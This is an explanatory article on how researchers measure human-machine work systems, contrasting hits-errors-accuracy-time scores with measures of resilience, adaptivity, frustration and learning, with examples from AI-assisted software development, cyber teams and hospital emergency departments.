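# Measuring the resilience and adaptivity of human-machine work systems

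## How the joint work of people and machines is usually measured

A work system is the people, machines, procedures and organisation that together do a job, studied as one unit. Examples are an airliner's crew with its autopilot, checklists and airline; a hospital ward with its infusion pumps; and a programmer working with an AI coding agent. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, mostly evaluate such systems by how well and how fast they carry out set tasks. A smaller body of research tries to measure resilience (roughly, the capacity to change when events go beyond what the system can already handle), adaptivity, how quickly people learn the work, whether they become expert at it, and whether people and machines can predict each other's next actions.

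### The work system as the unit of analysis

A railway case shows why the choice of unit of analysis matters. Klein and Wright (2016), in *Macrocognition*, describe an investigation of American trains that had run past stop signals. The obvious explanation was inattention by the locomotive engineers, and the remedies included a "Keep the Focus" programme. The investigators instead interviewed the engineers and watched them work. Each signal had several lights, and the red one was always on, so it carried no information. Growing traffic had pushed the signals so close together that engineers could not always tell which one belonged to their track. Trains had also grown longer, and some signals now stood behind the cab. An evaluator who studied only the engineer would have recorded a lapse in attention and missed these problems with the signals.

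The theory behind the larger unit comes from cognitive systems engineering, which Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out in the early 1980s, when computers were spreading through control rooms and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was recent. They define a cognitive system as one "that can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience" in order to hold off disorder (quoted in Bade, 2008, *Cognitive systems*), which means that it can control what it does. A joint cognitive system combines a cognitive system with at least one other, or with the objects and rules that it uses in its work (Sanderson, 2017, *Understanding Cognitive Work*). Two people qualify, as does a person with a tool, but a person alone does not. The analyst draws the boundary according to the system's purpose and the focus of the study (Baxter, *Cognitive Systems Engineering*). The system might be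 a nurse and a pump when the study concerns one dose of a drug, but it would have to include the pharmacy when the study concerns a ward's record on medication.

Woods treats agents, artefacts and the outside world as a triad that must be studied as a whole. Sanderson writes that data about the work must therefore come from qualified people who face authentic demands with representative tools. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) extends the same framework to AI agents, applying it to a large airliner with a single human pilot and an AI co-pilot, where the division of tasks changes with the flight situation.

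The thinking that goes on in such systems has its own name, macrocognition. Ward, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Macrocognition*, describe it as the study of how cognition adapts to complexity, particularly at work. Microcognition, by contrast, covers the components that laboratory psychologists isolate, such as working memory and attention. Lists of macrocognitive functions vary, but three recur:

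- Sensemaking is the deliberate effort to build a coherent understanding of an event or problem, and *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia*, a study of how doctors decide on a procedure, includes in it the sharing of that understanding with others.
- Replanning is the revision of a plan as conditions change. One model of it goes by the name "flexecution", short for flexible execution.
- Coordination is the fitting of one party's actions to another's.

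*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) extends the usual software usability checklists to cover support for such functions.

The best-known finding in the field comes from a study of fire commanders. Hutton (2019), in *Macrocognitive Models of Expertise*, reports that Gary Klein's team analysed 156 decision points and found that the commanders compared options in only 12% of them. In 80% they matched the situation to one they had met before and did what had worked then. The data came from observation and interviews, so they depend partly on what commanders could recall, but a laboratory study of students doing an unfamiliar task could hardly have found the pattern, since it rests on years of experience. Laboratory researchers objected to the lack of control in such studies. Klein and Wright concede a good deal, including that performance is hard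 to evaluate because macrocognitive research deals with tasks that have no correct solution.

### Hits, errors, accuracy and time

The usual scores assume a correct solution, or at least a clear target. Robert Hoffman, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, groups them under the acronym HEAT, which stands for hits, errors, accuracy and time. He uses the acronym in a book chapter on measurement, and *Measures and Metrics*, a set of slides by Hoffman and Stoney Trent of US Cyber Command, equates HEAT with traditional performance measurement. A hit is a target found or a goal reached. An error is a wrong action or a missed one. Accuracy is how correct the result is, and time is how long the work took. Many scores combine these, such as the number of sub-goals reached per hour.

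HEAT measures are well established, easy to collect and easy to compare. A NASA memorandum on standard human factors measures lists accuracy, error and time first. Research on people working with generative AI has produced much similar evidence. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to gather 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores, which puts seconds, error rates and quality ratings on one scale. They reversed the sign for measures where lower is better, such as completion time. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 cases where the experimenters had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

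That second comparison already treats person and machine as one unit because it scores them together, but it still measures task performance. Vaccaro and colleagues included only papers that measured task performance and excluded those that reported only users' experience, so their total cannot show what share of all research relies on such scores. They also state that their estimates do not establish how collaboration affects learning or skill retention.

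*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) makes the broader claim that research on human-AI teams values collaboration mainly for lifting "headline metrics". The measures that *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) collects from the literature include some exceptions, such as survey ratings of trust, the effort people have to put in, and how well an AI system communicates and resolves errors, alongside execution times and accuracy. Evaluations usually center on HEAT scores, and some researchers add other scores.

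### From a concept to a metric

Many authors call any score of joint human-machine work a metric, but Hoffman uses the word more narrowly. He defines a measure as a property together with a repeatable procedure for putting a value on it, and a metric as a threshold on that measure that someone uses to make a decision. *Metrics, Metrics, Metrics, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hancock and Bradshaw, 2010) sets out six steps from a measure to a metric, with intelligence testing as the example.

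| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual measurable | A concept from a theory, with instances that people can identify and count | Intelligence, in a theory that people differ in intellectual capacity |
| Operational definition | A repeatable procedure for counting or measuring | An intelligence test |
| Numerical scale | The distinctions, in categories or numbers, that the procedure yields | IQ, as the ratio of mental age to chronological age |
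| Measurement scale | A scale calculated from the numerical one | IQ as a percentile rank |
| Measurement | One observation with its value | One person's IQ and percentile |
| Metric | A value that decides something | A person at or above the 85th percentile at age 16 goes to college |

Each early step involves a choice that a critic could dispute. Trent and Hoffman illustrate this with a roller coaster. The park is concerned with safety, insurance and liability, and it picks physical stature as the measure. It defines stature as the height of a child's head against a vertical ruler, assuming that height is the part of stature that matters. The measurement is a particular child's height in inches, and the metric is the minimum height for the ride. Some parks replace the ruler with a wooden clown that children stand beside, which shows only whether they meet the minimum.

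The park's policy, not the ruler, determines where the threshold should lie. Trent and Hoffman give that policy as "Do not kill the customer or get sued." Hoffman and colleagues make the same argument about research programmes that ask scientists to supply "metrics" for a new technology. A score of 85% correct may be a useful standard in one setting and a dangerous one in another, and a gain of 35% may be large or negligible. There is no basis for choosing a number until someone states what the system is for and how much failure is tolerable, which Trent and Hoffman consider the research sponsor's job.

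An engineer can tell the park at what height the restraint bar begins to hold a child securely, and a sensible policy will use that fact, but the engineer cannot settle how much remaining risk the park should accept. Hoffman's position has changed a little. The 2010 article proposed a set of "universal" metric levels for comparing new work methods with old ones, whereas the slides, which cite that article, state that universal metrics do not exist because decisions depend on context.

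### A tool for mapping a computer network

Trent and Hoffman apply the scheme to military cyber protection teams, which defend priority networks of the US Department of Defense against priority threats. An obvious goal for such a team is to detect, characterise and mitigate an attack before it does any damage. Trent and Hoffman see two faults in using this goal as the metric. Blocking an attack can reveal the team's capabilities to the attacker, so a team may sometimes prefer to wait. The metric is also a raw performance score, which does not measure the work system as a whole. They conclude that an evaluator needs several measures.

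Their example is a software tool for one of the team's tasks, mapping a network. A good map shows the devices, the paths between them, the open ports, the connections to the outside, who holds which privileges and what normal traffic looks like. Trent and Hoffman ask whether the tool helps the team do the right things well (utility), whether it works when real teams use it (usability) and whether it fits their operational constraints (acceptability). They list thirteen measures under these three concepts. The last column of the table below shows which of them are HEAT measures.

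| Measure | What the evaluator records | Proposed metric | HEAT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Tasks completed with the tool | 6 | Yes (hits) |
| Efficiency | Time to complete the assigned tasks | Under 8 hours | Yes (time) |
| Accuracy | Completeness and correctness of the survey data | 90% of physical devices and paths | Yes (accuracy) |
| Data integration | Types of data behind the map | Five named types | No |
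| Transparency | Whether the tool can display which types of data it used | Yes | No |
| Map richness | Network attributes on the map | All device types and physical routing | No |
| Exportability | Formats for exporting the results | Visio, image and data | No |
| User feedback | Ease of use and learnability | 60% positive | No |
| Map interactivity | Whether users can explore and annotate the map | Both | No |
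| Support to job learning | Prompts for the normative processes of the job | Yes | No |
| Assistance required | Users' requests for help | 1 a day | No |
| Network load | Effect of the tool's scans on the network | None | No |
| CPU load | Processor use over time | To be determined | No |

Three of the thirteen are clearly HEAT measures. None counts errors separately, though a wrong or missing device would lower the accuracy score. Processor load has a measure but no metric yet, which would make sense if the threshold has to wait for a policy decision.

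The accuracy row shows how the steps connect. Suppose a test network has 200 physical devices and paths, and a team using the tool finds 184 of them. The measurement is 92%, and the tool passes. The calculation gives a missed printer the same weight as a missed server that controls every user's login. Whether that is acceptable is again a policy question. A sponsor who cared more about the servers could require the team to find all of them and accept a lower percentage for the rest.

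An evaluator could score several of the other ten rows by inspecting the software, without observing a team at work. Transparency, for example, gets a "yes" if the tool can display its data sources, whether or not anyone on the team looks at them or understands the map better as a result. Support to job learning has the same weakness, because the evaluator checks for prompts but doesn't test whether anyone learned the job. These rows cover properties that HEAT measures miss, but their operational definitions are loose enough that a tool could meet the metric without having the property.

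Two standard tests, reliability and criterion validity, can expose a gap of this kind. Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same value when someone repeats it or a second evaluator applies it, provided the thing measured has not changed. Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure's values agree with an independent outcome already accepted as the standard, at the same time or later. The check for prompts would probably be very reliable, because two evaluators would seldom disagree about whether a prompt is there. To establish its criterion validity, someone would have to show that people who trained on tools with the prompts later mapped networks better than people who trained without them.

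## What hits, errors, accuracy and time leave out

Trent and Hoffman want evaluators to use several measures because they doubt that task scores alone can show whether a work system is good. Their slides and two earlier articles that Hoffman wrote with others contain an argument for that doubt, which has three premises:

1. A new tool changes the work itself as well as its speed.
2. Evaluators take HEAT scores on tasks that they chose in advance.
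3. Systems with equal scores on those tasks can differ in how they cope with other tasks, in what their people learn and in what the work costs those people.

The conclusion is only that HEAT scores are insufficient, so an evaluator can accept the argument and still collect them. The argument depends mainly on the claim about equal scores. If two systems can score alike and still differ in something the sponsor cares about, an evaluator cannot tell from the scores which is better. The other two premises explain why this should happen often: a new tool creates work that nobody had listed, and unlisted work is not scored.

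### John Henry and the steam hammer

In the American legend, John Henry is a railway labourer who drives steel into rock with a hammer. He races a steam-powered machine, beats it and dies of the effort. A HEAT score would record a win, since he drilled further in the same time. It would omit his death, and so would not show that he could never repeat the performance. The legend also has worker and machine compete at a single task, whereas a work system combines them.

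Trent and Hoffman use the story to criticize a "faster-better-cheaper" focus, under which workers come to feel like slaves to the machine. When new software improves performance on a task, they would also ask whether it promotes continued learning and strengthens people's own motivation to do the job. Hoffman and colleagues had made the same comparison in 2010, when they complained about research sponsors who judge everything by its return on investment. They wanted evaluators to consider workplace culture and even the health of the wider community, but conceded that such effects are extremely hard to quantify. The legend illustrates how a score can omit something important, but it offers no way to measure what is missing.

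### A tool as a guess about how work will change

Hoffman, Marx and Hancock (2008), in *Metrics, Metrics, Metrics*, describe a new tool as a hypothesis about how cognitive work will change. The people who introduce it usually assume the change will be for the better, with faster decisions based on more evidence. They are sometimes right, but in the authors' experience the tool often also brings frustration and failures that cascade through the work.

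He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, had the records to check one such hypothesis. In June 2025 a software company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews, and merging it adds the change to the product. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

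| What the researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09 times. He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by between about 1.5 and 2.09 times, because part of the rise reached all developers at once and could have had other causes. Reviewing also changed. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and automated reviewers took over much of the work. The company's target metric did not measure these changes in reviewing.

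These figures support the claim that a tool changes the work as well as its speed, but they do not show that the work became worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and a company could lose some of that knowledge long before anyone had to undo a change.

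Data from elsewhere show the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code repositories of 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as reviewers had written in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. Comments on other pull requests had also fallen, to 46% of the early 2024 rate, although about 80% of these pull requests still had a formal human review. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents said that AI-written submissions had increased the number of pull requests they faced. However, *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) reports no evidence of a broad decline in code quality after open-source projects adopted AI. The large change in how people review is well documented, but any harm to the code has not appeared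 in these counts.

### Which tasks the evaluator scores

Evaluators who must choose tasks in advance tend to choose ones that are easy to isolate, such as writing code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much the result depends on that choice, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared their later output.

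Developers who used every kind of tool made 180% more commits, the small bundles of changes that programmers record, and contributed to 50% more projects. Releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. The true gap is a little smaller, because the 180% includes the output of agents that work alone. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, points out that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for those agents, which cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

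Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by weak links. People still have to review, test and release the code, and their pace limits everything before it. In the researchers' model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is how readily one can stand in for the other, at 0.25. A value below 1 means that more of one input helps little without more of the other. With equal weights, which are only an illustrative assumption, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula for a single stage, where X is the incoming code and H is human effort:

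Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code X and human effort H both start at 1, output Y is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

A company that timed its programmers at their desks would therefore have badly overestimated what it gained. This supports the critics' demand to measure the whole work system, but it is weak evidence against HEAT, because a release counts as a hit just as a commit does. The same holds for app use, which the researchers measured by counting downloads or ratings. They found more new apps in most of the four online marketplaces they examined, but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months.

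The number of times a task is scored also matters. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers estimated that, with four tries at each question, these five models would get all sixteen answers in a family right 85.8% of the time on average.

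Kelly and colleagues say this kind of widening is to be expected, since a model fails a family if even one of its sixteen answers is wrong. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance of sixteen right answers is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The models did better than that because they tended to fail repeatedly on the same questions.

The exam offers little support for the claim that equal scores hide real differences. Ranking the 18 models by consistency instead of single tries swaps only two neighbouring pairs. The choice of score matters much more when setting a threshold. At 90%, twelve models would pass on single tries but only one, GPT-6.2 Astra, would pass on consistency. However, both scores measure accuracy, and the exam's writers selected the questions because some model got them wrong. The exam also tested models without people, so it cannot show how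 a person and a model would do together.

### Frustration and automation surprise

The clearest example of what HEAT scores can miss is the burden that work places on the people who do it. Suppose two cyber protection teams map the same network with different tools, and each finds 184 of the 200 devices and paths in seven hours. One team works steadily. The other cannot tell why its scans keep stopping, restarts them by guesswork and keeps a private list on paper because nobody trusts the map. Their accuracy and time are the same, so a sponsor who saw only those numbers would have no reason to prefer either tool.

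Hoffman, Marx and Hancock proposed to measure this side of work, which they called negative hedonicity. The term covers the frustration, uncertainty and mistrust that badly designed technology causes. It also covers automation surprises, in which a machine does something its operator did not expect and cannot readily explain. They treat work-arounds, such as the second team's paper list, as part of the same subject. An evaluator can count some of these things, for example by logging each work-around or each time an operator asks what the machine is doing.

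Frustration itself is harder to measure, because the evaluator mostly has to ask people about it. UX Tigers, a site about user experience, discusses a study whose participants used computers for an average of 7.9 hours a day and reported being frustrated for a total of nearly an hour of that time. The site objects that the researchers did not watch these episodes, so there is no objective record of what went wrong. That objection is fair for causes and lost time, but a person's own report is probably the best available evidence of whether they felt frustrated.

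A low frustration score does not prove that a system is good, because a reviewer who approves changes without reading them closely may feel little frustration. Such measures are useful alongside HEAT scores but would be a poor replacement for them.

### What efficiency can cost

Hoffman and David Woods give a theoretical reason to expect hidden differences in how systems cope with trouble. In *Beyond Simon's Slice* (2011), they describe five trade-offs that limit what any macrocognitive work system can achieve. The most relevant here is between optimality and resilience. The more closely a system fits expected conditions, the worse it copes with others. Another is between efficiency and thoroughness, since a team that plans quickly will consider fewer contingencies. Woods's *How Human Adaptive Systems Balance Fundamental Trade-offs* (2013) applies the five to all human adaptive systems and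 links this research to the pressure on organisations to be "faster, better, cheaper".

The simplest mechanism is the loss of slack. Made of Bugs, a software engineer's blog, points out that a system running at full capacity has no room for extra load. Suppose a team can review 50 pull requests a day and usually receives 35. A manager notices the idle time and moves people elsewhere until the team can handle only 36. Accuracy stays the same, the usual work still gets done, and each review costs less. Then 45 requests arrive in one day. The original team would have finished them all, but the smaller team leaves nine undone. On an ordinary day, the only difference between the two teams' HEAT scores would have made the smaller team look like better value.

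Researchers in other fields describe similar conflicts. Markolf, Helmrich and colleagues, in *Balancing efficiency and resilience objectives in pursuit of sustainable infrastructure transformations*, find that making the best use of resources often conflicts with the redundancy and diversity that help infrastructure survive shocks. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) argue that trade-offs among performance, efficiency, robustness and flexibility apply to every natural or artificial system with a function. In a simulation of food supply chains, reported in *An agent based model representation to assess resilience and efficiency*, the networks that moved the most food held smaller stocks and had fewer alternative links, but how much this mattered depended on the type of shock.

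Some gains in efficiency do not make a system less adaptive. Made of Bugs gives the example of fixing a "dumb" performance bug, which can make a program faster and leave it more room to absorb extra load. The trade-off between efficiency and adaptivity becomes unavoidable only when the easy improvements have run out. A rise in efficiency therefore doesn't prove that a system has become less adaptive, but it is a good reason to check. The doubled load on reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study is an obvious place to look, but their data do not show how the reviewers would cope with a sudden surge.

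### When a score becomes a target

HEAT scores can also lose their value once people's rewards depend on them. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, traces this idea to the social scientist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim gives several reasons why measures fail. A correlation can weaken when people select on it. For example, height goes with skill at basketball, but the tallest players are seldom the best. An incentive can also change behaviour. If a teacher notices that good students ask questions and starts awarding marks for questions, students will ask many useless ones. Some measures are popular mainly because they are easy to obtain. Manheim's example is counting the lines of code a programmer writes, which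 is much easier than judging how well the code performs. In other cases the goal itself is muddled, so no measure can match it.

Developers could have met the company's "2×" target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues looked for signs of this but found that the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. Pull requests for features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, so routine maintenance did not account for the increase, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of it. The number of pull requests still measured roughly what it had before, which counts in favour of HEAT. The problems arose in reviewing, for which the company had set no target.

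He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. Reviewers could easily meet a target for coverage alone by approving changes without comment. Manheim suggests that designers imagine in advance how people will game a metric, use several metrics together, or keep some of them secret or choose them at random. For instance, a company could pick a few merged changes each month and ask the reviewers to explain them. People could game a score for resilience or learning as easily as a count of pull requests, so the same precautions would apply.

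### The case for HEAT

The strong practical argument for HEAT is that its scores are easy to collect, easy to compare and reliable. Two observers with a stopwatch and a list of correct answers will nearly always agree. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which some developers received an AI assistant that suggests code. Each trial was noisy on its own. Across all 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and so a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. A measure less reliable than a simple count of tasks would need even more people to reach that precision.

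Defenders can also challenge the claim about equal scores, because it concerns a fixed set of tasks. An evaluator could add rare faults and heavy loads to the set and repeat the tests some months later. Many differences in coping and learning, including any loss of skill among people who had come to rely on the tool, would then appear as differences in hits and times. The usual reply is that evaluators cannot sample events that nobody has foreseen. In 2010, Hoffman and colleagues raised the further difficulty that a proper series of controlled experiments on every relevant factor would take so long that the work would have changed before it ended.

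Their own solution was what they called the Designer's Gamble, in which the developers of a tool bet that it is good enough for its benefits to show in realistic conditions, with all the variation among people and situations left in. This changes the test conditions much more than the scoring, since they would still judge the tool by how well its best and worst users achieve the main goals of the task.

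Most of the proposed alternatives are also times and counts. He and colleagues use percentages of pull requests as evidence that review has thinned. Relaxation time, a candidate measure of resilience, is the time a system takes to settle after a disturbance. Trials to criterion, a measure of learning, is the number of practice attempts someone needs to reach a set standard. The dispute is therefore largely about what evaluators should time and count, and when. Frustration and motivation are the main exceptions, because evaluators can learn about them only partly from what people do and must rely on what people say for the rest.

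## Resilience, robustness and adaptivity told apart

Researchers disagree about what resilience means. Some use the word for fast recovery after a disturbance, some for steady performance throughout, and others for the ability to improvise when existing plans don't cover the situation. Relaxation time, which is how long a system takes to settle after a disturbance, measures only the first of these. Two evaluators who choose different meanings can rank the same work systems in opposite orders.

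### Beyond the competence envelope

*Measuring Resilience* (Hoffman and Hancock, 2017) defines resilience as the "systemic capacity to change" when circumstances push a system past its competence envelope, the range of conditions it can already handle. In *Outmaneuvering Complexity*, Woods includes plans, procedures, automation and contingencies in this envelope.

Suppose a hospital emergency department normally treats up to 12 patients an hour, and a written plan for calling in nurses and opening a spare ward raises the limit to 18. One night 16 patients an hour arrive and the staff follow the plan. They show adaptivity by switching from one prepared way of working to another. If waiting times stay as short as usual, the department also shows robustness, which means keeping performance from degrading. Then a train crash brings 40 patients in an hour, more than the plan covers. If the staff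 work out a new arrangement, they show resilience. Son, Peres and Sasangohar give the example of putting patients in hotel rooms after a mass-casualty incident in *Conceptualizing Multiagency Emergency Management System as Joint Cognitive System*.

Waiting times may well double on the night of the crash. The department would then be resilient without being robust, because Hoffman and Hancock's definition of resilience requires a system to change but not to do so quickly or successfully. *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) adopts the definition for experiments on teams flying a simulated drone, and adds that the system must respond rapidly and recover. Some such addition is necessary because otherwise a team that reorganises itself into something worse would also count as resilient.

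Adaptivity differs from resilience here in that it uses alternatives that already exist, but many authors do not separate the two. *The need for general adaptive capacity* reports that most resilience scholars treat adaptive capacity as the essential feature of resilience, and finds that the concept lacks a sound theoretical basis. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) defines adaptive capacity as the potential to adjust patterns of activity to future changes. That definition covers both calling in the nurses and inventing the hotel ward.

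To keep them separate, an evaluator has to know where the envelope ends. This is fairly easy in a laboratory, where experimenters decide what the training covers and can then cause a failure it left out. Woods (2016) warns in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that outside the laboratory the boundary may be blurred and keeps moving, and that the people responsible for a system easily become overconfident about where it lies. The department's limit of 18 patients an hour might be 15 on a night when two experienced nurses are on leave.

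Other definitions do not depend on the envelope. *Introduction to the RAG* (Hollnagel, 2010) defines resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance to keep operating under "both expected and unexpected conditions". Systems engineers use a broader definition. *System Resilience*, by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues, reports a working group's wording, "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity", and counts avoiding adversity as one way to achieve it. Under either definition, the emergency department was resilient on the first night too. These definitions suit an engineer who needs the service to continue by whatever means. They are less useful for finding out whether a work system can cope with something new, because a good score may come entirely from preparations for familiar trouble.

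### Woods's four senses

*Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts the competing uses of "resilience" into four groups. The examples in the table continue the emergency department story.

| Sense | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Return to normal after a shock | Waiting times are back to normal by the next afternoon |
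| Robustness | Keep performing under disruptions that its designers understood | A power cut does not interrupt treatment |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretch beyond its boundaries when surprised | Staff open a temporary ward in a hotel |
| Sustained adaptability | Remain able to adapt as conditions keep changing | After ten years and a merger, staff can still improvise |

A change can make a system more resilient in one sense and less resilient in another. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make it harder for the network to rebound. A utility that replaced its wooden poles would probably have fewer failures but slower repairs, so it would have to say whether it wanted robustness or rebound before anyone could call the network more resilient.

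Graceful extensibility is the sense closest to Hoffman and Hancock's definition, since both concern what happens when a system reaches the limits of its existing abilities. Woods introduced the term as the opposite of brittleness, which is a rapid collapse in performance when events push a system past its boundaries. For example, two emergency departments might perform equally well up to 18 patients an hour. At 20, one slows down and starts treating the worst injuries first, while the other loses track of who is waiting and stops functioning. The second is brittle, but observing it at 16 patients an hour would not have revealed this.

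Woods describes three ways in which systems become brittle. In decompensation, a system uses up its capacity to respond while the trouble is still growing. In working at cross-purposes, each group pursues its own goals and makes the others' work harder, as when a ward protects its free beds and leaves patients waiting in the emergency department. In the third, a system gets stuck in outdated approaches. Woods's example is the space shuttle Columbia, which was lost after an organisation under production pressure discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its boundaries.

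Sustained adaptability takes much longer to observe than the other three. The hotel ward shows that the department could improvise on one night with the staff it had then. A single test cannot show whether the department will keep that ability, because that depends on later decisions about hiring, budgets and training.

### Speed of return and size of disturbance

Ecologists had already separated two meanings of resilience. *A shared future*, an article on chemistry and sustainability, describes engineering resilience as the time an ecosystem takes to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and ecological resilience as its capacity to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping its essential function and structure. The second idea comes from the ecologist C. S. Holling. *A Design of the Resilient Enterprise* explains that speed of return is not enough, because a disruption can push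 a complex system over a threshold, after which it moves towards a different state instead of returning.

A small model shows how the two can diverge. Let *x* be the number of patients waiting beyond the usual number, and suppose that a long queue makes patients sicker, so that each needs more care. One equation with this behaviour is

dx/dt = −kx(1 − x/a)

The parameter *k* sets how fast a small queue shrinks, and *a* is the threshold. The queue shrinks to nothing if *x* is below *a* and grows if *x* is above it, because the right-hand side is then positive. Engineering resilience depends mainly on *k* and ecological resilience on *a*, and neither determines the other.

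In an invented example, one department has *k* = 1 per hour and *a* = 10, and another has *k* = 0.2 per hour and *a* = 50. When four extra patients arrive, the first department cuts the excess to one in about 1.8 hours, and the second takes about 7.2. An evaluator who timed only this recovery would prefer the first department. But when 20 extra patients arrive, the first department's queue grows without limit, while the second's still shrinks. Any evaluator who tests only small disturbances risks the same mistake.

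Speed of return matches Woods's rebound. The size of disturbance that a system can absorb is harder to classify, because it depends on how much the system can change and still count as the same system. *Resilience definitions*, from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), raises this question about absorbing shocks. For the department with a ward in a hotel, the answer depends on the assessor's purpose. A health authority counting treated patients would say that the department had absorbed the shock, but an inspector checking its normal procedures might not.

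### Two uses of "robustness"

Robustness has a similar ambiguity. Grimm and colleagues define it as the capacity to overcome *novel* perturbations without any loss of performance. Woods applies the word to disruptions that people have already modelled well, and in the Increment interview *Dr. David D. Woods* he describes it as the ability to withstand known risks. A team reported as "robust" may therefore have passed every test its designers thought of or, more impressively, maintained its output through something nobody had thought of.

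*Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise* (Alderson, 2019) defines robustness as some property of a system staying the same under particular perturbations. Anyone who uses the word should specify the property, the system, how much change still counts as staying the same, and the perturbations. For a cyber protection team, the property might be the share of devices that the team finds, and the system might be the team with its mapping tool. A drop of no more than five percentage points might count as staying the same, and the perturbations might be the failure of any single scanner. Grimm and Woods differ only in which perturbations they include.

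Alderson's form also helps show how a system can be robust and fragile at once. Woods quotes the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, who wrote in 2000 of systems that are robust to the perturbations they were designed for, "yet fragile to unexpected perturbations and design flaws". Designers have limited money and time, so they protect a system against the disturbances they can list. Each protection adds parts and rules, and the rules are written for a particular kind of disturbance. When a different kind occurs, the protection may do nothing or even make matters worse.

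Suppose a control room has a backup data link that takes over when the main link goes silent. Engineers test it every month by cutting the main link, and it always works. One day the main link starts repeating old readings. Because it has not gone silent, the backup never starts, and the operators, who have had no reason to distrust the display for years, act on stale numbers. Alderson gives real examples from computer networks in which outsiders turn a useful mechanism against its users. The internet forwards data from any sender as best it can, so attackers can easily flood a website with traffic.

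Alderson conjectures that no design can overcome this trade-off. Evaluators need only the weaker claim that success against foreseen events proves little about unforeseen ones. A robust system may still handle some events its designers did not foresee. For example, nurses whom a hospital keeps in reserve for winter flu would also be useful after a chemical leak.

### Four cases

The first case is a backup generator that starts when a hospital loses mains power. It shows robustness to a foreseen disturbance, and the change of supply is a simple, automatic kind of adaptivity. It does not show resilience in Hoffman and Hancock's sense, because a power cut lies well inside the hospital's competence envelope. Brtis and colleagues would count it as resilience, since they list backup power among the means of achieving it. An evaluator can cut the mains repeatedly, time the gap in supply and count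 the failed starts. This is the easiest of the four cases to measure, so evaluators may be tempted to measure it instead of resilience.

A team that improvises a new procedure during an unfamiliar failure shows resilience. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a blog post on Woods's theory, describes how operators can change a system during such a failure so that it works properly again, and calls this graceful extensibility. To check that the response was new, the measurer needs a record of the team's procedures and training from before the failure. During the failure, the measurer can note when the team abandoned its old procedure, what it did next and whether performance recovered. One success could still be luck. If the team writes the procedure down and uses it again the next month, the second use shows adaptivity, because the competence envelope has grown.

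The third team keeps its output steady only by using up its last reserves. Its members are working double shifts, every spare machine is running, and the customer has noticed nothing. Judged by output alone, the team is robust to the present disturbance. Woods would call it close to saturation, the point at which current demands exhaust a system's capacity to respond. One more absence could make it fail. Output may stay flat until then, so a measurer must also record the remaining reserves: uncommitted staff, hours of rest, stock and idle equipment. Steady output is also ambiguous because, as Grimm and colleagues point out, a small change in performance between a failure and the task after it can come from a team that the failure hardly affected or from one that did badly both times.

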